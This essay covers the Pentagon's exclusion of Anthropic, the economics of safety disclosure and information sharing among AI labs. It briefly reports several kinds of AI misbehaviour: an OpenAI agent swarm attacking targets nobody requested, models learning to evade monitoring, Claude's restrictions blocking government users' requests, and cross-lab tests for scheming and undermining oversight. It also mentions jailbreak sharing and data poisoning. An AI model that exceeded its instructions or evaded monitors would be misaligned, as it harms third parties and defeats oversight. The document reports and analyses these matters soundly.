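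Amodei wrote in emails to the department that the bans came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic was sharing this safety information with the government voluntarily.

At the February meeting, Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a supplier whose products could endanger national security. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The company estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

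The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The court also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In its memo, the department partly blamed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the memo's author wrote to Amodei that a deal was "very close".

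On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the second law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic had argued that it cannot switch Claude off remotely. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the department will need new versions.

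The two rulings are compatible on the law, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition, but they conflict on why the government acted. The California court found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

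Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also listed the case as ongoing in November. For now, only the exclusion under the second law stands, not the designation under the first.

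The two accounts of the government's motive have different consequences for disclosure. If the California court is right, Anthropic got into trouble for criticising the government in public, and a company could lower its risk by reporting in private. Private reporting would help less under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, which treats a company's ability to train its model to refuse tasks as part of the risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A company that fully describes its safeguards to a department that also buys its models could therefore be supplying evidence for its own exclusion.

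That is an inference from the ruling, which did not concern a company that had merely disclosed something. But being open about a restriction gave Anthropic no protection. Judge Henderson dissented, and according to Bot Mutiny she did not think the law covered a supplier that was "honest and upfront" in enforcing its restrictions. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

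The government's position has some merit. A military that plans operations around a model needs to know that the next version will do what it asks, and even the California court agreed that the department may choose another supplier. A company could also avoid exclusion by accepting the department's terms.

There is little evidence that the dispute has made companies more secretive. In briefs supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions by interested parties rather than examples of withheld information.

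Anthropic had more reason than any other company to distrust the government, but still told officials about Mythos. It briefed them before letting outsiders use the model, which it announced on 7 April, less than six weeks after Trump's order. However, it also had much to gain from showing officials that they needed its help. It briefed several agencies, which suggests that a company can distrust one department and still work with others. A safety agency that buys no models and has no say in military contracts might therefore be told more than the Pentagon.

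### Why companies disclose, and why some ask for laws

Secrecy about new models does not always benefit companies, which is why they advertise what their models can do. Even a dangerous ability can be good publicity. When Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, it also let customers and investors know how capable the model was.

Bad test results are harder to explain as advertising. Anthropic has published a higher estimate of the risk from its own models and has admitted mistakes in its testing. A company may do this because admitting faults makes its favourable claims more believable, because customers need to know where a model fails, or because its leaders think the public should know. Such results usually appear in a system card at release, when rivals will soon be able to use the model and the information has lost much of its commercial value. They are therefore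 weaker evidence against the economic argument than bad news published while a model is still secret.

The strongest contrary evidence is that several companies want the law to require disclosure. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI thinks every state law should require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Anthropic has the most extensive transparency proposals. Microsoft has proposed annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs, and Google favours annual audits. Meta does not mention outside audits and says little about transparency reports.

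A careful company can benefit from a law that requires disclosure. Suppose two companies each discover that their new model is good at writing malicious software. The first publishes the result and describes its safeguards, and the second says nothing. A customer comparing the models may choose the second because it has no known problem. If both companies have to publish, the first no longer risks losing customers by being honest, and its better safeguards become a selling point. It can also read its rival's results. The economic theory of disclosure deals with how far customers would take the second company's silence as a sign of a problem if no law required it to publish.

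A large company may have a self-interested reason to support disclosure rules. If it already writes system cards and employs a team of testers, a legal duty to do so adds little to its costs, while a smaller competitor has to start from nothing. Pielemeier and colleagues note that some competitors, including Cohere, have objected to the recent calls for regulation.

Companies may also support disclosure to avoid rules they would like less. Having to report is less of a burden than needing a licence, and one national rule is easier to follow than many state ones. OpenAI describes state laws as a bridge to a national standard, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork of rules. Companies can also propose details that favour them. For example, the audits Google proposes would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company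 that promised little could pass easily.

Self-interest does not explain everything developers do. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use when giving them up might have saved it billions of dollars. The refusal may have helped its reputation, but it was a very expensive way to gain that benefit.

A company's support for a disclosure law is weak evidence of its motives, because a sincere company and one that wants to burden its rivals could both support it. Proposals that would burden the company itself are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI both want legal protection for whistleblowers across the industry, which would make it easier for their own employees to report them. Anthropic also proposes assigning assessors to companies at random, so it could not choose a lenient one.

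## Whether market pressure is enough to make companies disclose

If customers treat a company's silence as a sign of bad results, the company may have to publish its results even though no law requires it to. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, made versions of this argument. In the process, which economists call unraveling, companies with good results disclose first. This makes silence look worse, so companies with middling results disclose too, until only those with the worst results stay silent. If unraveling worked for AI, a disclosure law would add little.

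### How unraveling works

Suppose many companies sell AI models that differ only in how safe they are. Each model has a safety quality between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company knows the quality of its own model, but buyers don't, so they pay a price equal to the quality they expect given what the company has told them. A company can publish the true figure or say nothing, but it can't lie.

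1. If no company publishes, buyers expect a quality of 0.5 and pay every company 0.5.
2. Every company above 0.5 can earn more by publishing, so it does.
3. Buyers now know that a silent company is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so they pay it only 0.25.
4. Companies between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by publishing. Once they have done so, buyers pay a silent company 0.125.
5. The silent group halves each time. After seven rounds, fewer than 1% of companies are still silent.

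The process can't stop partway, because buyers pay each silent company a price based on the average quality of the silent group. The best company in that group is above the average, so it would earn more by publishing.

Unraveling doesn't depend on competition. In Grossman's example, a single seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If a box has no label, the buyer should conclude that it is empty. Grossman was interested in single sellers because buyers know least about new products, which often have only one maker.

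Milgrom imagined a salesman who can be vague but can't lie. If the salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a sceptical buyer assumes that the product only just meets it, so the salesman does best by telling the buyer everything. A reader could apply the same reasoning to a system card that puts a model below a danger threshold but gives no score, and assume that the model is only just below the threshold.

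Grossman concluded that if information costs nothing to pass on, there is "no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". He assumed a law against lying, so he was arguing only against a further duty to speak. He also thought a broad duty could do harm. Under such a duty, buyers who suffer a loss can sue the seller for leaving out an important fact, so a cautious seller publishes an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant, and buyers may be unable to find the facts that matter.

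### What has to be true for it to work

Unraveling depends on five conditions:

- Disclosure costs the company nothing.
- Buyers can check what the company tells them.
- Buyers know that the company has the information.
- Buyers care about the information and will pay more for good news.
- Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Some safety information comes close to meeting all five conditions. For example, a business that wants a model for customer service cares how often the model's answers are made up, can test this itself, and would be suspicious of a supplier that refused to discuss it.

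Information about dangerous capabilities is much harder for a buyer to check. Grossman had in mind claims like a seller's statement of a diamond's weight, which anyone with a scale can verify after the sale. He contrasted them with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A company's claim that its model would give little help to someone building a biological weapon is closer to the doctor's, because a customer can't safely test it and may never find out if it is wrong.

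Grossman suggested warranties for cases where buyers can't check quality but can see when a product fails. A seller who knows a car is reliable can cheaply promise to pay for breakdowns. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers should suspect the car is bad. An AI company could likewise promise to compensate customers if its model leaked their data. But a warranty works only if someone can trace the harm to the model and the company can afford to pay. No AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so buyers would learn little about the risk from its promise to do so.

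Buyers also have to know what to ask. Grossman noted that a disclosure law seems useful when a product, such as a house, could have so many defects that a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". Frontier models pose the same problem because they gain abilities that customers haven't thought of. A customer who has never heard of a model finding flaws in web browsers won't notice when a company doesn't say whether its model can.

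### When disclosure is costly

Disclosure can be expensive if a company has to pay for an audit or if rivals learn something useful. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983, and Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a simple version.

Call the cost *c*, and suppose that companies with a quality above some level *T* publish while the rest stay silent. The silent companies lie between 0 and *T*, so buyers pay them the average, *T*/2. A company exactly at *T* would get *T* by publishing but lose *c*, leaving *T* − *c*. At the dividing line the two choices are equally good:

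*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent, which is the bottom 20%. If it costs 0.25, half of all companies stay silent. At 0.5, no company discloses, because even a perfect one would be left with 0.5 after paying the cost, and buyers already pay that much when every company is silent.

The effect is large because a disclosure cost of a tenth of the best model's value keeps a fifth of companies from disclosing. Buyers pay these silent companies 0.1, which is the average quality of their models, so buyers aren't misled on average. But they can't tell a model at 0.19 from one at 0.01. That is a serious loss for safety because the models buyers can't tell apart are the most dangerous ones.

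Companies would also be better off collectively if none of them disclosed. With a cost of 0.1, 80% of them publish, so the average company spends 0.08 on disclosure and is left with 0.42. If they could all commit to never publishing, each would receive 0.5. But Smith points out that the cost may not be a loss to society, because a company's disclosure can benefit others. If a rival uses published test results to fix the same fault in its own model, the public gains from what the first company counts as a cost.

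The cost of disclosure, treated so far as the same for every company, depends in practice on what the news would lead rivals to do. As Smith explains, some good news discourages rivals. A company that has found a cheaper way to make its product is glad to announce it, because competitors may cut back. Other good news attracts rivals, such as evidence of strong demand for a product they could also make, and companies tend to keep that quiet. A warning about the flaw-finding model could attract rivals in the same way.

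A company's silence is harder to interpret if sharing the best news would do it the most harm. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can lead an outsider to act against the company, for example by entering its market. In some outcomes of the model, companies disclose only moderate results and withhold the best and the worst. A buyer who assumed the worst about every silent company would then be wrong about some of them.

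Disclosure can reduce profits even when publishing is free. Hotz and Xiao show that a company with a high-quality product may choose not to reveal its quality, because better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price. Companies then compete harder on price, and all of them earn less. This could happen in AI if published safety results convinced customers that several models were equally safe, and they then chose the cheapest.

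The burden of disclosure can't easily explain every case in which AI companies stay silent. For example, most signers of the White House commitments scored zero for protecting model weights. A company could describe its security in general terms with little effort, so unraveling, in which customers assume the worst of companies that stay silent, should have forced most of them to do so. They may have feared helping thieves, but it is at least as likely that few customers asked.

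### When buyers cannot tell who has tested

Companies also withhold information that rivals couldn't use. Dye (1985) argued in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers hold back news that would change their company's share price but not its future earnings because outsiders don't know whether a manager has any news.

Suppose again that disclosure is free, but only a share *p* of AI companies have tested their models. The others don't know their own quality and can't prove that they don't know. Buyers can't tell whether a silent company never tested its model or tested it and got a bad result. The untested companies have an average quality of 0.5, which raises the price buyers will pay for a silent company's product, so companies with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for untested ones.

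Tested companies again publish if their quality is above a dividing line, *T*. The silent group has two parts: the untested companies, which are a share 1 − *p* of the market with an average quality of 0.5, and the tested companies below *T*, which are a share *pT* with an average of *T*/2. At the dividing line, the price of silence equals *T*:

*T* = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

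Multiplying out gives *pT*² + 2(1 − *p*)*T* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*T* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*))/*p*.

| Share of companies that have tested | Tested companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies hiding a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

More testing leads to more disclosure, but slowly. Even when 90% of companies have tested, nearly a quarter of those withhold the result. As the last column shows, when half the market has tested, most silent companies have no result to disclose, so a buyer who accused one of hiding something would usually be wrong. The accusation would usually be right once almost every company has tested, because most of the silent ones would then be withholding a result.

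A similar problem arises when every company tests but some tests are inconclusive. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller announces a good result and stays silent about a bad one, so buyers can't tell the bad result from an inconclusive test. They then pay slightly more for a bad product than it is worth. AI tests can be inconclusive too, as many of Anthropic's were for Mythos Preview.

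Smith thinks Dye's theory fits drug trials well, because outsiders don't know when the results will arrive. He thinks it fits company earnings less well, because a company must know something about its own earnings. Frontier AI is more like drug trials, because outsiders often don't know that a new model exists, let alone whether anyone has tested it for a particular danger.

A safety framework can strengthen the market pressure to disclose, even if the company that publishes it doesn't promise to disclose anything. Suppose a company announces that it tests every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. If customers believe that it does, they know it has results. They can no longer explain its silence by assuming that it never ran the tests, so the silence is more revealing.

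### How people read silence

The calculations so far assume that buyers work out exactly what silence implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in the laboratory. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to show it to a second player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. The first player couldn't lie, so a hidden number should have been the lowest.

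The players who knew the numbers showed the good ones and hid the bad ones. Many of the players who had to guess took a hidden number to be better than it typically was. The players who hid numbers expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average. The guessers' mistake was greatest when they didn't get repeated feedback about what the other side had been hiding.

A little gullibility is enough to stop unraveling. Return to the first example, in which disclosure is free and every company has tested, but let a share *s* of buyers treat a silent company as average and pay it 0.5. The other buyers reason correctly and pay *T*/2. If a company sells to both kinds of buyer, each at the price that buyer will pay, the dividing line is where

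*T* = 0.5*s* + (1 − *s*)*T*/2, so *T* = *s*/(1 + *s*).

If a quarter of buyers are gullible, the bottom 20% of companies stay silent, the same share as when disclosure cost 0.1. If half are gullible, the bottom third stay silent.

Corporate customers may be harder to fool than the players in the laboratory, since they employ specialists and can question suppliers directly. But they seldom get the feedback that the players needed. A company that buys a model with an undisclosed weakness may never find out, and accidents are rare enough that a single customer learns very little from its own experience.

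Customers also have limited time, and system cards can be long. Milgrom studied a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman knows. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This may be enough for someone buying a car, where a few strengths can make up for a weakness. It is less useful for AI safety, because a model that does well on 19 tests can still be dangerous if it fails the twentieth.

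According to Smith, researchers who fitted these models to companies' earnings forecasts found that managers announce bad news more often than the models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for honesty, or may fear that investors will sue them if they delay. Both motives could apply to AI companies, which deal with the same large customers and government agencies year after year. But only the concern for reputation is purely market pressure, since a manager who fears a lawsuit is responding to the law.

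### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If market pressure doesn't bring out the information, a law could make companies publish whatever they find, but a company can obey that law by not testing. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

Suppose a company's model is equally likely to have a quality of 1 or 0, and the company doesn't know which. A test that reveals the quality costs *k*. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and they can't see whether the company has tested the model.

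| Rule and buyers' beliefs | Company expects if it tests | Company expects if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| It must publish any result, and buyers take silence to mean no test | 0.5 − *k* | 0.5 |
| It may hide a result, and buyers pay 0.5 for silence | 0.75 − *k* | 0.5 |
| It may hide a result, and buyers assume that it has tested | 0.5 − *k* | 0 |

If the company must publish its test results, testing gives it an even chance of receiving 1 or 0, an average of 0.5 minus the cost of the test. Without a test it receives 0.5 for certain, so it never tests, however cheap the test is.

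If the company may hide a bad result, testing can't leave it worse off, apart from the cost *k*. A good result brings 1. A bad one brings 0.5, the same as not testing, because the company stays silent and buyers treat it as untested. The average is 0.75, so the company tests whenever *k* is below 0.25.

Buyers would eventually notice, and the third row of the table shows what happens then. Once they expect the company to test, they take silence to mean a bad result and pay nothing for the model. The company now has to test to show that its model isn't bad, and it will do so if *k* is below 0.5. Only a company with a good result publishes, so buyers can infer the quality even from silence. In this example, buyers therefore get full information when the company is free to hide its results, although they would get none if it had to publish them.

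Companies may not do the right amount of testing when they can hide the results. In the example, the test doesn't improve the model, so if the company would have sold it anyway, society has spent *k* only to change the price. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality under Imperfect Information*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that companies often test more than is best for society. Compulsory testing could leave people better or worse off.

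This objection is weaker for AI safety tests, because a company that learns its model is dangerous can repair it, add safeguards or decide not to release it. The usefulness of test results also weakens the case against mandatory disclosure, since a company that needs to know whether its product works will test it whatever the law says. The risk that companies will avoid testing is greatest for tests with no commercial use. Checking whether a model could help someone make a toxin is expensive and doesn't improve the product for ordinary customers, and a bad result could delay the model's release.

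If the law requires companies to disclose, it therefore also has to require them to test. It has to specify which dangers they must test for and when, because a company that can choose the test may choose an easy one. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who decide what information to produce about their own products, and found that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate. In their model, a public authority could get better information and reduce wasteful spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

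If a company reports only that its frontier model passed a test, readers can't tell whether the testers had two days with the model or two months, or whether the safeguards were on or off. A law that required companies to "test for cyber risks" would let them choose the conditions that favoured them.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The theory's biggest problem when applied to AI is that much of the possible harm would fall on people who never bought the model. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the harm falls on the patients rather than the model's other customers. Economists call such harm an externality, and buyers have little reason to pay more to avoid it.

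Suppose that, in the disclosure-cost example, customers receive only a share *b* of the benefit of safety, so they pay *b* times the quality they expect. A company of quality *T*, at the dividing line, gets *bT* − *c* by publishing and *bT*/2 by staying silent. These are equal when *T* = 2*c*/*b*. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the bottom 20% of companies stay silent if customers receive the whole benefit, and the bottom 40% stay silent if customers receive half of it. If customers receive a fifth, no company publishes.

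When disclosure is free, even a small *b* is enough for complete unraveling, because companies still gain from a slightly higher price. But published information doesn't make companies safer if the price barely responds to it. Suppose a company could spend 0.3 to raise its model's quality from 0.4 to 0.9. Society would gain 0.5, which is more than the improvement costs. If customers receive only a fifth of that benefit, the company can raise its price by only 0.1, so it doesn't improve the model, even though everyone can see the model's quality. For the company to improve it, someone other than the customer, such as a regulator or a court, has to act on the information.

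Customers and the public sometimes want opposite things from a model. A security firm may pay more for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and other customers may prefer one that refuses fewer requests. Companies advertise such features but have much less reason to say how easily a criminal could misuse them.

At the end of his paper, Grossman himself warned that costly search or disclosure creates important externalities, and that readers should treat his advice against disclosure laws with "extreme caution". He was not referring specifically to accidents or attacks that harm outsiders, but his warning applies even more strongly to them.

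People who aren't customers can still put pressure on a company. If courts make AI companies pay for harm to third parties, investors and insurers will want to know how likely that harm is and will be suspicious of a company that won't tell them. Employees may refuse to work for a developer they consider reckless. These pressures could make companies disclose more than their customers demand. But liability depends on law, and investors and insurers can ask for the information in confidence, which leaves the public no better informed.

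Market pressure is weakest before a model goes on sale, because unraveling works through the price buyers pay and an unreleased model has no price. In the test case, the company with the flaw-finding model sells nothing based on it between January and June. Its customers are buying an older model, and the company's silence about a new one they've never heard of gives them no reason to pay less. Most makers and users of the flawed software may never buy anything from the company, so it loses no sales by leaving them uninformed.

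## Sharing safety information between competing companies

A warning about an unreleased model is more directly useful to rival companies than to customers, because the rivals' own models may have the same faults.

### What rivals could usefully tell one another

Information about attacks on safeguards is the easiest kind to share. A jailbreak prompt that works on one model often works on others, so a company that shares the prompt lets its rivals block it, while revealing almost nothing about how it builds its own models. Information about attackers is similar. If one company closes a criminal's account, the criminal can open another with a competitor the same day, unless the first company has told the competitor what to look for.

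A warning about a dangerous capability helps rival companies more than other safety information does, because they learn what to test for. They also learn what they could build, so sharing the warning puts the sender at a greater competitive disadvantage.

Companies could also tell each other which safety methods have failed. If one company spends four months on a way of monitoring its models and finds that they learn to evade it, a short note could save its rivals the same work. Researchers tend to publish what works, so rivals are unlikely to learn of the failure elsewhere.

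An incident at one company is useful to its rivals if they learn what caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, since Anthropic and others have had similar but less severe ones. A company can only do that properly if it knows why the agents behaved as they did.

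### Why each company would rather receive than give

Suppose companies A and B each hold a warning that the other could use. A company gains 5 by receiving a warning and loses 2 by giving one, because its rival then fixes its own model sooner and competes better. The table shows what each company ends up with.

| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A loses 2, B gets 5 |
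| **A stays silent** | A gets 5, B loses 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 more by staying silent than by sharing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would have got 3 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

These numbers don't fit every warning. If a scandal at one company would frighten customers away from all of them, a company may gain by helping a rival avoid one, and it will then share the warning without any agreement. The dilemma is worst for dangerous capabilities, where a company loses the most by warning its rivals.

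The result can change if the companies deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose they exchange warnings every month, and each stops for good if it discovers that the other has held something back. Let *p* be the chance that the exchange lasts another month. A company that always shares can expect 3/(1 − *p*) in total. One that holds back and is caught at once receives 5 and then nothing. Sharing is at least as good if *p* is 0.4 or more, which is the loss from giving a warning divided by the gain from receiving one.

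In practice, a company can't easily see what its rival has withheld. If it has a chance *q* of noticing each month, and the exchange has a chance *p* of lasting another month, a rival that always withholds information can expect a payoff of 5/(1 − *p*(1 − *q*)). When *p* is 90%, sharing is better for the rival as long as *q* is above about 7%, but when *p* is 50%, *q* has to be at least two-thirds. A company that expects to pull far ahead of its rivals may estimate *p* to be very low, since it will soon have little to learn from them.

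Kolt and colleagues propose exchanging information only with companies that contribute. This is a way to enforce reciprocity, but a company could comply by contributing trivial warnings. A trusted intermediary could judge whether contributions are useful. It could also remove the sender's name, so that a warning reveals less about who has built what. Members then couldn't tell which of them was holding back, so the intermediary would have to track what each one contributes.

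### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded safety body, acts as an intermediary of this kind. It began in July 2023 with a mandate to set up ways of sharing information, but its members did not sign an agreement to do so until March 2025. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on the agreement's scope and legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

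The Forum has six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them are parties to the agreement. xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The agreement covers:

- **Flaws** in models, including jailbreaks and "data poisoning", in which someone plants harmful examples in the data used for training.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and the people behind them.
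- **Capabilities of concern**, such as those that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that let a model act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their tests and safeguards or training a model to close a known safety gap. The three categories do not mention failed safety methods, and incidents have no category of their own, although a company could report the flaw that caused one. The Forum restricted the first exchanges to its members. It plans to try sharing with other frontier companies and is exploring what it could share with governments.

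The Frontier Model Forum has said little about how much its members use the agreement. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks. In May, the Forum said that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. These accounts omit the number of warnings, who sent them and any particular repair, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies exchange warnings or whether any warning has concerned an unreleased model.

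Still, this is more than Wang and colleagues could find, because their evidence ended three months before the agreement. It also goes further than the White House commitments required. But sharing under the agreement is voluntary too, so companies are still tempted to receive information without sharing their own.

One reported use of the Forum benefits the companies commercially. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers. Preventing this has a safety benefit, because distillation transfers a model's capabilities but not its safeguards, as the Forum's director told Congress in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). Distillation also lets competitors copy an expensive product cheaply,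 so each company would want to stop it even without a safety reason.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. This concern is reasonable, though it also serves the interests of the Forum's members. A law can avoid the problem by basing the duty on what happened, regardless of whether the company told anyone else, so that a company has no reason to keep the matter from its rivals to avoid reporting it.

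### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each gave the other access through its API, the interface that customers' software uses, and relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model. They published their findings on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for flattery, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight, among other things. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while o3 matched or beat Anthropic's models on many of the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's tests covered jailbreaks, made-up answers, scheming and whether a model gives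 priority to the right instructions. The Claude models often refused to answer when they were unsure, which made them less likely to state something false but also less useful.

Both companies had already released all of these models, so neither learned about a capability the other was keeping secret. OpenAI had launched a newer model, GPT-5, by the time the findings came out. An ordinary customer could have run many of the tests, although not with the safeguards relaxed. The exercise was valuable mainly because each company's researchers looked for problems the other's might have missed, and because each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products.

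OpenAI and Anthropic also published their results despite a commercial dispute. Earlier that August, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The testing came before the ban, however. An exchange involving unreleased models would be a harder test of the companies' willingness to cooperate, because each would have more to lose.

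### How far antitrust law stands in the way

American companies often cite antitrust law as a reason not to cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps.

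Sharing jailbreaks is unlikely to cause trouble under this test, because it gives customers safer products and does not stop anyone from competing. Sharing release dates is riskier, since companies could use them to avoid launching against each other, and agreeing to develop models more slowly is riskier still.

The Forum's agreement is evidence that companies can share warnings under existing law, but they may have to pay lawyers and wait. They also have less official guidance than before. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the very end of its term, and that in February 2026 the two agencies asked for views on possible new guidance. That June, Meserole asked Congress to clarify which security information companies may share. *Enabling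 Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter cooperation even when it is clearly beneficial.

The dispute became public in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that AI companies coordinate to slow the development of more capable models. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company did not think it had to delay beginning until there was an exemption or a new law. OpenAI's policy chief then said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

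On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

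Huamani (2026) notes in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case also does not depend on an exchange of safety information, so a victory for them would not make it illegal to warn a rival about a jailbreak. But the complaint gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against even asking whether a form of cooperation is legal, because a plaintiff may use the question as evidence.

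Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought that official guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Such agreements carry more legal risk than sharing warnings. Several experts suggested that companies ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe work.

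*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). For warnings about attacks and flaws, Miller's view fits the evidence best, because six competitors have been exchanging them since 2025. The arguments for and against an exemption are both stronger for talks about the pace of development.

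Companies that share information about cyberattacks have clearer legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange signs of an attack, details of software flaws and defensive measures without breaking antitrust law. It also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and exempts what they send to the government from disclosure under freedom-of-information laws. Companies must remove personal details irrelevant to the threat. The Act does not protect price fixing or the exchange of plans for future competition.

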